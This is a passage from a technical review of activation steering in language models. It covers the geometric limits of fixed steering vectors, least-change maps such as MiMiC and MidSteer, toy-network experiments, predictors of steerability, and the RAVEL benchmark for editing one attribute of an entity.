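Whether such a v exists depends on the convex hull of the rivals' weights, which is the set of all their weighted averages (with no negative weights). If w_t lies outside the hull, a flat boundary separates it from the hull, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary serves as v. If w_t lies inside the hull, it equals Σ a_k w_k for some weights a_k that add up to 1, and then for every v

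Σ a_k (w_t − w_k)·v = 0

Any added vector that increases t's lead over one of these rivals must reduce its lead over another, because the weighted average of the leads is always β = b_t − Σ a_k b_k. If β is zero or negative, the model never predicts t. If β is positive, the model predicts t only while t's lead over each rival k with a positive a_k is between 0 and β/a_k. One vector therefore can't make the model predict t on two inputs where t's leads over k differ by β/a_k or more. In the example, β and both weights are 0.5, so this limit is 1. The leads of t over C are 1.5 on the casual input and 0.5 on the neutral input, a difference of exactly 1, so no single vector works for both.

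Suppose no two values share the same readout weights. If the target's weights lie outside the convex hull of the others, then for any finite R, a large enough fixed vector moves every activation of length at most R to the target. If they lie inside the hull, no fixed vector does this once R is large enough, but the target may still be reachable if the inputs happen to lie close together. For example, subtracting 1 would send inputs at 0.8, 1 and 1.2 to B.

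The hull condition comes from work on which words a model can produce at all. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) credits Demeter and colleagues (2020) with the version without biases: a class whose weights lie inside the hull never gets the highest probability. Biases can give such a class a bounded region where it wins, like B's interval. Without biases, any value that wins at some activation h also wins at every positive multiple of h, so h itself can serve as the steering vector. Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models. Only 13, all translation models, had words that can never win, and most of those words were rare, noisy vocabulary entries.

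With two values, the hull is a single point, so a fixed vector always suffices if the weights differ. With three, a fixed vector fails only if the target's weights lie on the line segment between the other two values' weights, which would be a coincidence for vectors of 4,096 numbers. It can fail in more ways when an attribute has more values, which is one reason to vary that number in toy experiments. Weights just outside the hull can be almost as much of a problem as weights inside it, because the vector may have to be very large. If B's logit were 0.5 + 0.01y, for example, y would have to rise by more than 50 before B had the highest logit on every input.

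### What a large shift costs

A large shift also changes everything else the model computes from the same coordinates. If y raised the logit of one value of a second attribute by 0.05 per unit, a shift of 50 would add 2.5 to that logit and multiply the value's odds by about 12. The side effect disappears only if v is perpendicular to the differences between the second attribute's readout weights.

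The target itself can also go wrong. Free text has many formal words, and they don't all gain equally from a push toward formality. With a linear readout, a token's probability rises with λ only while its own gain per unit of strength, w_k·v, exceeds the average gain, with each token counted in proportion to its current probability. That average keeps rising, so tokens overtake one another and then fall back. In this invented vocabulary of three words, the gains are 2, 1 and 0:

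| Steering strength | "heretofore" (gain 2) | "consequently" (gain 1) | "so" (gain 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

At strength 2 the model uses various formal words, but at strength 4 it mostly writes "heretofore". *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how token probabilities depend on strength and describes a useful range where the probabilities of off-target tokens are already falling and those of target tokens are still rising.

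Adding a fixed vector can cause problems in later layers that don't arise with a linear readout. Two inputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart after the usual rescaling, here to length 1. Adding (0, 10) to both before rescaling leaves them only about 0.2 apart, so the next layer receives a much weaker signal about which input it has. A ReLU can erase the difference altogether. With a shift of −2, the three inputs of the example become −3, −2 and −1, which ReLU all maps to 0.

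In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B away from toxic text by adding a fixed vector to the last activation before the readout. A classifier's average toxicity score fell from 0.163 without steering to 0.076 at strength 1 and 0.029 at strength 2. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, rose from 3.44 to 4.03 and then 6.60. The similarity between the prompt and its continuation fell from 0.387 to 0.335 and then 0.264. No layers followed the steered one, so the higher perplexity and lower similarity came from the readout itself and from the model continuing its own steered text.

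### Matching means and covariances

The hull condition assumes that someone knows the readout weights, but developers usually have only examples with and without the target value. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) look for the affine map that makes two groups of examples indistinguishable to linear classifiers while changing the activations as little as possible. They consider a concept with two values, such as toxic and non-toxic. The map changes an activation h from toxic text to Wh + b and leaves activations from non-toxic text unchanged.

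Their criterion is affine guardedness. A map guards a concept if no linear classifier trained on the mapped activations predicts the concept better than one that always gives the same answer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the map gives the two groups equal mean activations. With squared error, for example, the best linear predictor depends on the activation only through its covariance with the label, which equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the share of examples with label 1 and μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means. Equal means make this covariance zero, so the best linear predictor is a constant. A nonlinear classifier may still tell the groups apart.

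The first result of Singh and colleagues finds the map that equalises the means with the smallest expected squared change. It requires finite means and covariances, and the answer is

h' = h + μ_target − μ_source

for source examples. The reason is short. The expected squared change equals the squared length of the average change plus the variance of the change. The constraint fixes the average, so the best map has no variance and adds the same vector to every source example. This argument doesn't use linearity, so no nonlinear map could equalise the means with a smaller change either.

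That justifies adding the difference of means at strength 1, but only to source examples. Ordinary fixed-vector steering adds the vector to every input, which moves both means equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore have to decide which activations to steer. When they steered short biographies from male to female, they used a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy. When they steered generated text, they changed the activations that were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

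Equal means also don't guarantee the target prediction. In the three-value example, neutral inputs already have the same mean as the mix of casual and formal inputs. The concept "neutral or not" is therefore guarded without any steering, so the least-change map changes nothing and the model still predicts A and C. With a linear readout, equal means ensure that the source and target examples have the same average logits, but the logits of individual source examples can be far above or below that average.

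The second result also matches the covariances, so that the two groups have the same spread as well as the same centre. With Σ_s and Σ_t for the covariance matrices of source and target, the least-change map has

W = Σ_s^(−1/2) ( Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2) )^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2) and b = μ_target − Wμ_source

Singh and colleagues call this map MiMiC. For a single coordinate, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Suppose the neutral inputs in the example had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The casual and formal inputs together have a standard deviation of 1, so W is 0.1, and the map moves them to −0.1 and 0.1. The model then predicts B for both, which adding a fixed vector could not achieve.

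MiMiC requires that both groups vary in every direction of the activation space. A few hundred examples can't meet this requirement when activations have 4,096 dimensions, because they vary in fewer directions than there are examples. For Llama 2 7B, Singh and colleagues first reduced the activations to 768 dimensions. If both groups are normally distributed, equal means and covariances make their distributions identical. Otherwise, differences can remain that a nonlinear classifier or a later layer can use.

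Such differences can be large. Simai and colleagues trained new probes to detect toxicity in the final activations of Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were right 86.8% of the time on unmodified activations, 99.2% after mean matching and 71.3% after MiMiC, compared with 50% by chance. Mean matching evidently left, or even added, a signal that linear guardedness doesn't rule out.

The covariance map also did better when Singh and colleagues predicted professions from the biographies. They measured how much the classifier's success at recognising a profession differed between men and women. On Llama 2 activations, this gap was 0.143 without steering, 0.139 after mean matching and 0.085 after MiMiC, while accuracy hardly changed (78.6%, 79.7% and 78.3%). But they trained a new profession classifier after each intervention, so these results don't show what a finished model would do with the steered activations.

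Both theorems compare two fixed sets of activations at one layer. They don't cover text generation, where each new activation also depends on the words the model has already produced under steering. Singh and colleagues fitted their maps to the last token of complete human-written sentences, then applied them at every step of generation in GPT-2 Large. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and averaged the highest toxicity score per prompt. This average was 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with mean matching and 0.29 with MiMiC, while perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. DExperts, which relies on extra fine-tuned models, reached a toxicity of 0.21 at a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suspect the gap is partly due to fitting the maps on complete sentences but applying them at every generation step. The maps are also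 limited by being linear.

A least-change guarantee applies only to the squared distance between activations, which weights all directions equally. A short move along a direction that later layers depend on can therefore damage the text more than a long move in another direction.

### Switching one concept for another: MidSteer

Singh and colleagues divide all examples into two groups. Making a model write stories about motorcycles wherever it would write about horses is a different problem, because most text is about neither. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using the covariance between the activation and a label for each concept.

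Setting the covariance between the activations and a label to zero prevents linear classifiers from detecting that concept. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that directional ablation, h' = h − (u·h)u, does this with the least change to the activations if they have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Under the same assumptions, reversing the sign of the covariance gives the reflection h' = h − 2(u·h)u. This swaps a concept with its opposite, so a model that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

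MidSteer makes the switch one-way. Let a be the covariance of the activation with the source label (horse) and c its covariance with the target label (motorcycle). The method finds the least-change affine map after which the covariance with the source label equals c. For activations with mean zero, equal variances and no correlations, the general formula reduces to

h' = h + ( (a·h) / |a|² )(c − a)

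The fraction measures how much of the horse direction an activation contains, and the map replaces that much of a with c. An activation with no component along a does not change. For ordinary activations, the formula also rescales by their covariance matrix, which Gaintseva and colleagues estimated from 50,000 samples. The theorem assumes finite variances and a nonzero a, so the model has to represent the source concept at least partly linearly at the chosen layer.

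In the three-value example, consider a switch from casual to neutral with equally many inputs of each tone. The covariance of x with the label "casual" is −1/3, and with "neutral" it is 0. Only W = 0 maps −1/3 to 0, so MidSteer sends every x to 0 and the model always predicts B. Formal inputs also become neutral, even though the switch was meant only for casual ones. With only one coordinate, MidSteer can't move casual inputs without moving formal ones. The theorem guarantees the smallest total change, but does not guarantee how any particular third concept is affected.

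The one-way switch shows clearly in generated text. Gaintseva and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 14B from horses to motorcycles, then asked it for a short story about a motorcycle. The model wrote about an old stallion named Max with the reflection, and about a motorcycle named Racer with MidSteer. They also tried to switch Llama 2 7B Chat from toxicity to helpfulness. A judge model rated four unrelated concepts, such as creativity and mathematics, from 0 to 10. In the table, "Reflection" means h − β(u·h)u, where β is the strength.

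| Method and strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Reflection, 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| Reflection, 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

The reflection at strength 5 multiplies the toxic component by −4 and ruins much of the unrelated text without lowering toxicity. MidSteer lowers toxicity by about a quarter without visibly worsening the results in the other columns. But helpfulness, the target of the switch, never rises above its starting level. The optimality theorem also explains little of the result, because it applies at strength 1 and to one layer at a time, while these runs used strengths of 3 and 5 at every attention layer.

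### Exact steering with a conditional decoder

All the guarantees so far concern averages. Simai and colleagues prove one for individual inputs under stronger assumptions. They assume that an activation is a function x = f(u, c), where c is the concept value and u is everything else. They also assume that f never gives two different pairs (u, c) the same activation, and that u and c are statistically independent.

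They train an encoder e, which turns x into a code z, and a decoder d, which rebuilds x from z and c. One part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the other penalises statistical dependence between z and c. To steer, they encode the activation and decode it with the target value c':

x' = d(e(x), c')

If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, the result is exactly f(u, c'), the activation the input would have had with the target value and everything else unchanged. The proof below is for discrete variables.

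1. For a fixed c, different u's must get different codes, or the decoder couldn't rebuild them.
2. Since z is independent of c, every concept value must produce the same codes with the same probabilities.
3. Matching the codes for c with those for c' therefore pairs up the u's in a way that preserves their probabilities.
4. If the only such pairing matches each u with itself, u has the same code under both values, and decoding it with c' gives f(u, c').

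Step 4 needs a separate assumption. Suppose u is a topic, either law or medicine, and the two are equally common. The encoder could give formal legal text the same code as casual medical text, and formal medical text the same code as casual legal text. Reconstruction and independence would both be perfect, but making a casual legal answer formal would also change its topic to medicine. If 60% of the texts were legal, the codes would have different frequencies in formal and casual text, so this encoder would violate independence.

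Real attributes are rarely independent of everything else. In the toxicity data that Simai and colleagues used, the topic of a prompt alone predicted whether it was toxic 71.4% of the time, against a chance rate of 50%. To measure the effect of such dependence, they built a synthetic test with a four-valued concept and a known f, so that they could compare each steered activation with the correct one. The squared error was 0.011 when u and c were independent, 0.056 at a medium level of dependence and 0.206 when u fully determined c. Leaving the activation unsteered gave an error of about 1.5. However, a classifier detected the target value in every case at every level of dependence, so checking only the target value would have missed a nearly twentyfold rise in the error.

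Perfect reconstruction is harder still in a language model. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final activations of Qwen2.5 7B with decoded ones at every step, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the fault lay in the reconstruction. They therefore kept the original activation and added only the difference between two decodings:

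h' = h + β[ d(e(h), c') − d(e(h), c) ]

Reconstruction errors that the two decodings share cancel out. With perfect reconstruction and β = 1, this equals the exact conversion. At other strengths the theorem no longer applies, and in practice Simai and colleagues raised β to 2 and 3 to lower toxicity further. To compare methods fairly, they chose strengths at which the continuations stayed about equally close to their prompts:

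| Method | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Fixed vector | 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| MiMiC | 0.9 | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
| Conditional decoder | 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |

The decoder does slightly better than the fixed vector on both toxicity and perplexity, on 1,000 prompts with 20 generated tokens each. Gaps this small are unreliable, because running the unsteered model on a different type of graphics processor changed 232 of the 1,000 continuations. Toxicity also has only two values here, and with two values and a linear readout, a fixed vector can always reach the target. The more flexible methods would have a better chance of showing an advantage on an attribute with a middle value, such as neutral tone.

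## Experiments on small networks with known attributes

Geometry can show whether any fixed vector reaches a target value, but a developer still has to find that vector from a limited number of examples. Researchers can study both problems together in small networks with known attributes, which is harder to do in a language model. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that nobody can currently identify or control how a language model truly represents a behaviour.

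If the attributes in Krasheninnikov and Krueger's toy classification task were colour, shape and size, steering might aim to make the network answer "red" for every input while keeping its answers for shape and size correct. Krasheninnikov and Krueger compared several functions for changing the activation, from adding a fixed vector to more flexible functions that use projections, and made the task harder in three ways.

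### Density, number of attributes and number of values

Density is roughly the number of features divided by the number of activation dimensions, where each value of each attribute counts as one feature. A hypothetical network with 8 attributes of 4 values each has 32 features. If its activation has 16 dimensions, the density is about 2 features per dimension.

Holding more features than dimensions sounds like superposition, which Krasheninnikov and Krueger say their setup does not model. But the values of one attribute exclude each other, since an input can't be both red and blue, so they can share a few dimensions without overlapping with any other attribute. In the invented network, each attribute could have its own dimensions at all of these widths:

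| Width | Features per dimension | Dimensions per attribute | Possible arrangement of the 4 values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 1.33 | 3 | Corners of a tetrahedron |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | Corners of a square |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | Points on a line |

A fixed vector can reach every corner of the tetrahedron or the square when the readout is linear and its weights for each value point toward that value's position, because each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others. On a line, two of the four values lie between others, as neutral tone did. Suppose the values are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the network predicts whichever is nearest. The interval for the value at 1 runs from 0 to 2, so an input at −3 needs a shift between 3 and 5 to land in it, while an input at 3 needs a shift between −3 and −1, and no single shift works for both. Making the network narrower can therefore prevent a fixed vector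 from solving a task that it could solve before.

Steering several attributes at once adds a separate difficulty. If the target is a red, square and large input, a vector that helps with colour may disturb shape. Examples that match the target also become scarcer. If an experimenter draws inputs at random from the invented network, one in four has the right colour, but only one in 64, or about 16 in 1,000, has the right values for all three attributes.

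Adding values to an attribute creates more alternatives to the target value, but it also raises the density. Going from 4 values to 8 doubles the number of features in the invented network from 32 to 64, so at width 16 the density rises from 2 to 4. To isolate the effect of the number of values, an experimenter would also have to widen the network to 32 to keep the density at 2.

### Harder tasks and smaller datasets

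Krasheninnikov and Krueger describe their findings qualitatively in the abstract of *Steering Clear*. Fixed vectors did worse as the task became harder. The more flexible methods did worse on harder tasks only when they had too little data. With little data, fixed vectors usually beat the flexible methods at any difficulty.

The last finding holds even though, on some hard tasks, no fixed vector can reach the target on every input. The reason is a trade-off that Braun describes. A method can be too simple to make the required change, or so flexible that it learns the wrong change from a small sample.

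Fitting to a small sample can cause a large error. Suppose an experimenter has n pairs of activations of width 16, taken before and after an input's colour changes to red, and each coordinate of the second activation has random noise with variance 1. A fixed shift has 16 numbers to estimate, and a full affine map has 16 × 16 + 16 = 272. If the experimenter fits both by least squares, the noise adds a squared error of about 16/n to the shift and 272/n to the map.

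| Pairs | Error from noise, fixed shift | Error from noise, affine map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.16 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0272 |

With 100 pairs, the flexible map is better only if it removes more than 2.56 of the squared error that the best fixed shift would leave. With 10,000 pairs, it has to remove only about 0.026. A fixed shift leaves more error on a harder task, so the flexible map should need fewer pairs to outperform it, but with few enough pairs the fixed shift is still better.

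The number of examples at which the ranking of methods changes depends on the network's width, the noise and the task, so the number found in a toy network is weak evidence of how many examples a language model would need.

### A shift that depends on the activation

Low-rank Representation Steering (LoReSt), like LoReFT, restricts an affine map to a few directions. Krasheninnikov and Krueger introduce it in *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* (2024), again with a toy classification task. LoReSt adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. One way to write such a change is

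h' = h + Mh + b

where M is a matrix of low rank, meaning that Mh always lies in a space of few dimensions, and b is a constant vector.

The four values on a line show what the extra term can do. With M = −0.8 and b = 0.8, the new activation is 0.2x + 0.8:

| Original activation | Amount added | New activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1.6 | 1.4 |

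All four inputs fall between 0 and 2, so the network predicts the target value for each. The inputs also keep their order, which a later layer could use.

According to the abstract, LoReSt did better than steering vectors in constrained activation spaces and when steering required more complex transformations, but it used data less efficiently on easy tasks. In *Steering Clear*, when data was scarce, fixed vectors usually did better on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

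The LoReSt paper and *Steering Clear* share authors and a toy task. They may be two versions of one paper, so they should probably not count as independent evidence. An index of machine-learning papers places *Steering Clear* at the NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interventions in foundation models, but the NeurIPS programme for that workshop lists the LoReSt paper and not *Steering Clear*.

Krasheninnikov and Krueger also found that layer normalization significantly helped both LoReSt and steering vectors. Layer normalization subtracts the average of an activation's numbers from each number and divides by their standard deviation, which puts all activations at about the same scale. This plausibly helps by limiting overshooting. Suppose two inputs need pushes of different lengths to become red, and a strength that suits one pushes the other three times too far. Rescaling brings both activations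 back to a scale that the next layer was trained on. Language models also normalize their activations, so a toy network without this step could make steering look worse than it would be in practice.

In other respects the toy networks make steering look easier. Their attributes don't vary by degree, so a network that assigns "red" a needlessly high logit still gives the right label. In a language model, the same overshoot could make an answer too formal. The toy networks also make only one prediction per input, so errors can't build up as they can in generated text. Krasheninnikov and Krueger ran no experiments on language models in either paper.

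### Activations built around a known direction

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, supply the superposition that the 2024 papers lack. They want to know whether the activations used to compute a steering vector already reveal how well the vector will work. For the synthetic part of the study they don't train a network. They construct activations from a formula:

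x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + β_m v_m

Here v₀ is the true direction of the target attribute, and the other v's are noise features, which stand for everything else an activation might encode. All directions have length 1. In each activation, only k of the β's, chosen at random, are nonzero, and these follow the normal distribution N(3, 2). The coefficient α follows the same distribution, except that its mean is 3 + Δ/2 in positive examples and 3 − Δ/2 in negative ones. The gap Δ is at most 1.8, so the target attribute does not stand out from the noise features in a single activation.

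Bhattarai and Alhanai draw 400 contrastive pairs and compute the CAA vector μ, the average difference between the positive and negative activations. Because they chose v₀ themselves, they can measure how well μ recovers it:

π = (μ·v₀) / |μ|

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It equals 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. To see what affects recovery, Bhattarai and Alhanai varied five settings:

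| Setting | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Width of the activation | 512, 768, 2,048, 4,096, 5,120 |
| Noise features per dimension | 1, 10, 100 |
| Largest overlap allowed between two features (ε) | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24 |
| Active noise features per example (k) | 20, 40, 80, 120 |
| Gap between positive and negative examples (Δ) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 |

The first four settings combine into 300 structures. With five gaps and four random seeds for each, this makes 6,000 runs.

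The main quantity they test as a predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. For example, if μ has length 2 and the two groups have total variances of 6 and 10, the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25. A high ratio means the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each.

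Another measure is mean alignment, the average cosine between μ and the difference within each pair. Manifold capacity is higher when a flat boundary can separate the two groups in fewer random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates the number of directions along which the pair differences vary. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with recovery, active noise features and overlap. Spearman correlation compares how two quantities rank the runs.

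| Measure | Recovery of the true direction (π) | Active noise features (k) | Largest overlap (ε) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Mean alignment | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio mainly reflects whether the steering vector recovers the true direction, and depends little on how many features are active or how much they overlap. To check that pooling different structures did not create the correlation between the ratio and recovery, they computed it separately within each of the 300 structures and found a median of 0.92. The correlation between intrinsic dimension and recovery disappeared within structures, so the pooled value of −0.42 reflects differences between structures.

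### Why the correlation with recovery is so high

Most of the 0.91 follows from how averages behave. Let T be the two total variances added together, and let n be the number of pairs. If the noise in positive and negative examples is independent, μ equals Δv₀ plus a random error whose expected squared length is T/n. (The noise must be at least partly independent here. If both members of a pair had the same noise, it would cancel, and μ would always point along v₀.) When the features hardly overlap, the typical values are therefore

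π² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + T/n) and SNR ≈ (Δ² + T/n) / T

Combining them gives

π² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With n fixed at 400, recovery depends almost entirely on the signal-to-noise ratio. The correlation is below 1 because chance mostly determines both quantities when the gaps are small.

Reading the 2 in N(3, 2) as a variance, and assuming a large dictionary of features with little overlap, the first formula gives these approximate values of π for 400 pairs:

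| Gap Δ | 20 active noise features | 120 active noise features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Results improve with a wider gap and worsen with more active features, which is consistent with the modest negative correlation between k and the signal-to-noise ratio. The errors in this experiment come from a limited sample, so more data would reduce them. With a gap of 0.8 and 120 active features, increasing the sample from 400 pairs to 4,000 would raise π from 0.30 to about 0.70. It would also lower the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.0027 to 0.0005, because random error would lengthen μ less. When the ratio is this small, it can only be used to compare datasets of the same size.

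In real training data, other features can differ along with the target attribute, and adding more examples doesn't fix this. Suppose the formal examples also use harder words, so that word difficulty, one of the noise features, has the same gap of 1.8 as formality. With 20 other noise features active, μ would then point halfway between the two attributes, apart from random error. Recovery would drop from 0.86 to about 0.65, while the signal-to-noise ratio would rise from 0.010 to 0.017. Bhattarai and Alhanai give the noise features the same distribution in both groups, so this never happens in their runs. A high ratio in a language model could mean that the vector represents the attribute alone, or that it also represents something that accompanies the attribute in the training examples.

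The near-zero correlation with overlap is also weaker evidence than it appears. The setting ε limits only the overlap between the two most similar features in a dictionary that can contain 512,000 of them, so the typical overlap may hardly change when ε does. Some combinations of settings can't satisfy the limit. The Welch bound implies that any 51,200 directions in 512 dimensions include two with an overlap of at least 0.044, which is above the smallest limit of 0.04.

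### The same ratio in six language models

The constructed activations never pass through a model, so they can't show whether better recovery leads to better steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai study this in six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A language model has no known v₀, so they correlate the signal-to-noise ratio directly with steerability, the slope of the preference score against steering strength.

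The experiments use 38 multiple-choice datasets. Twenty-six cover personas, such as agreeableness or a willingness to take risks. Five cover truth in different domains, from definitions to facts inside a work of fiction. The other seven come from a safety benchmark, where one option is the correct (safe) answer and the other is incorrect. The experiments compute the CAA vector and the signal-to-noise ratio on half of each dataset and measure steerability on the other half. Each combination of a dataset and a layer is one observation.

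Across all models, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, is 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Some of this correlation could arise because certain layers have high ratios and high slopes for every dataset, or because certain datasets have them in every layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai removed each effect in turn by subtracting the layer or dataset average from both quantities.

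| Model | Correlation | After removing layer averages | After removing dataset averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

A developer would first want to know whether one attribute will be easier to steer than another. The relevant correlations, in the column without layer averages, remain between 0.64 and 0.79. The last column is about choosing a layer for a given attribute. Its correlations look just as strong, but the corresponding rank correlations are lower, from 0.43 for Qwen 3 14B to 0.70 for Llama 3.2 3B. A few layers with very high values of both quantities may account for part of the difference. Neighbouring layers also produce similar activations, so the observations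 are far from independent and the reported confidence intervals, typically about 0.1 wide or less, may be too narrow.

The simplest measures, the signal-to-noise ratio and mean alignment, were the most useful. Mean alignment did almost as well as the signal-to-noise ratio, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.82. Manifold capacity did worse in every model, and the correlation for intrinsic dimension never exceeded 0.39.

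There is a less interesting reason why the ratio might predict steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai add λμ to the activations without first rescaling μ to a standard length. A longer μ therefore tends to give a steeper slope, and its squared length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Their own breakdown for the persona datasets shows how far this explanation goes:

| Model | Correlation of steerability with squared length of μ alone | With the full signal-to-noise ratio |
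| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

In the Llama models, vector length alone has almost no linear relation to steerability, so the spread within the groups must matter. In the Qwen and Gemma models, length alone accounts for much of the correlation, and in Qwen 3 4B it predicts steerability better than the full ratio does. Repeating the experiment with all vectors scaled to the same length would show how much predictive power remains.

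Even then the result would be only a correlation, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that some third property of a dataset could cause both good separation and good steering. To test for a cause, one could vary the separation of the training activations while holding the attribute and the model fixed, for instance by choosing pairs with more or less distinct answers, and check whether steerability changes too. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested only CAA, so it is unclear whether the ratio would predict anything about a gradient-trained vector.

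All the answers were option letters or similarly short choices. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure whether free-form answers stayed fluent when they steered the most steerable attributes. A developer could use the ratio to discard unpromising attributes before a steering experiment, but would still have to read the generated text to check its fluency.

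## Tests that change one fact about an entity and keep the others

Facts about cities make it possible to test a real language model against answers as definite as the labels in a toy network. A model that places Paris in France should also give its language as French and its continent as Europe. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether an intervention can change one of these answers while leaving the others as they were. Their dataset, whose name stands for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, covers five types of entity:

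| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

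For their experiments on Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 2,800 entities and the prompts on which the model was most accurate. The model answered 94% to 97% of the resulting questions correctly, depending on the entity type, so most wrong answers after an intervention result from the intervention.

### Swapping part of an activation

The test uses an interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from one input into another. To give Paris the country of Tokyo:

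1. Run the model on a source prompt that mentions Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and save the activation s at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run the model on a base prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and take the activation h at the last token of "Paris" in the same layer.
3. Replace the part of h thought to hold the country with the same part of s, and keep the rest of h.
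4. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer, which should now be "Japan".
5. Repeat the swap on questions about the other attributes. After "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

The part to swap is often a subspace, described by a matrix W whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The new activation is then

h' = h + WᵀW(s − h)

With a single direction u, this becomes h' = h + (u·s − u·h)u, which is the projection map with its level c set to u·s, where s is Tokyo's activation.

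A steering vector adds the same amount to every city, whereas a swap, like any projection map, adds the difference between the city's current value and the target value. Steering would also need a separate vector for each target country, and RAVEL's cities lie in 158 countries. A swap can use one subspace for all of them because the source supplies the value.

A swap has no steering strength, but the size of the subspace plays a similar role. Huang and colleagues found that swapping more dimensions generally changed the target attribute more often and also disturbed the other attributes more.

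### Scoring the change and the side effects

For a target attribute such as country, there are two scores and their average:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute that the model answers with the source's value after the swap.
- Iso (for isolation) is the share of questions about another attribute that the model still answers with the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
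- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Here is an invented case with three other attributes, in which one method swaps far too much and another far too little:

| Question about Paris | Right answer after the swap | Large subspace | Tiny subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | Japan | Japan | France |
| Language | French | Japanese | French |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Europe |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris |

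The large subspace has a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 1/3, so its Disentangle score, the average of the two, is 0.67. The tiny subspace has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. Any method that changes nothing will score about 0.5, so a score is only meaningful if it is well above that.

### Which methods found the right part

All the methods compared make the same kind of swap but differ in how they select what to swap. The simplest replaces the whole activation. Two others express the activation as either principal components or sparse autoencoder features, then use a classifier to select those that best predict the attribute. A linear probe method looks for the directions a classifier needs to detect the attribute.

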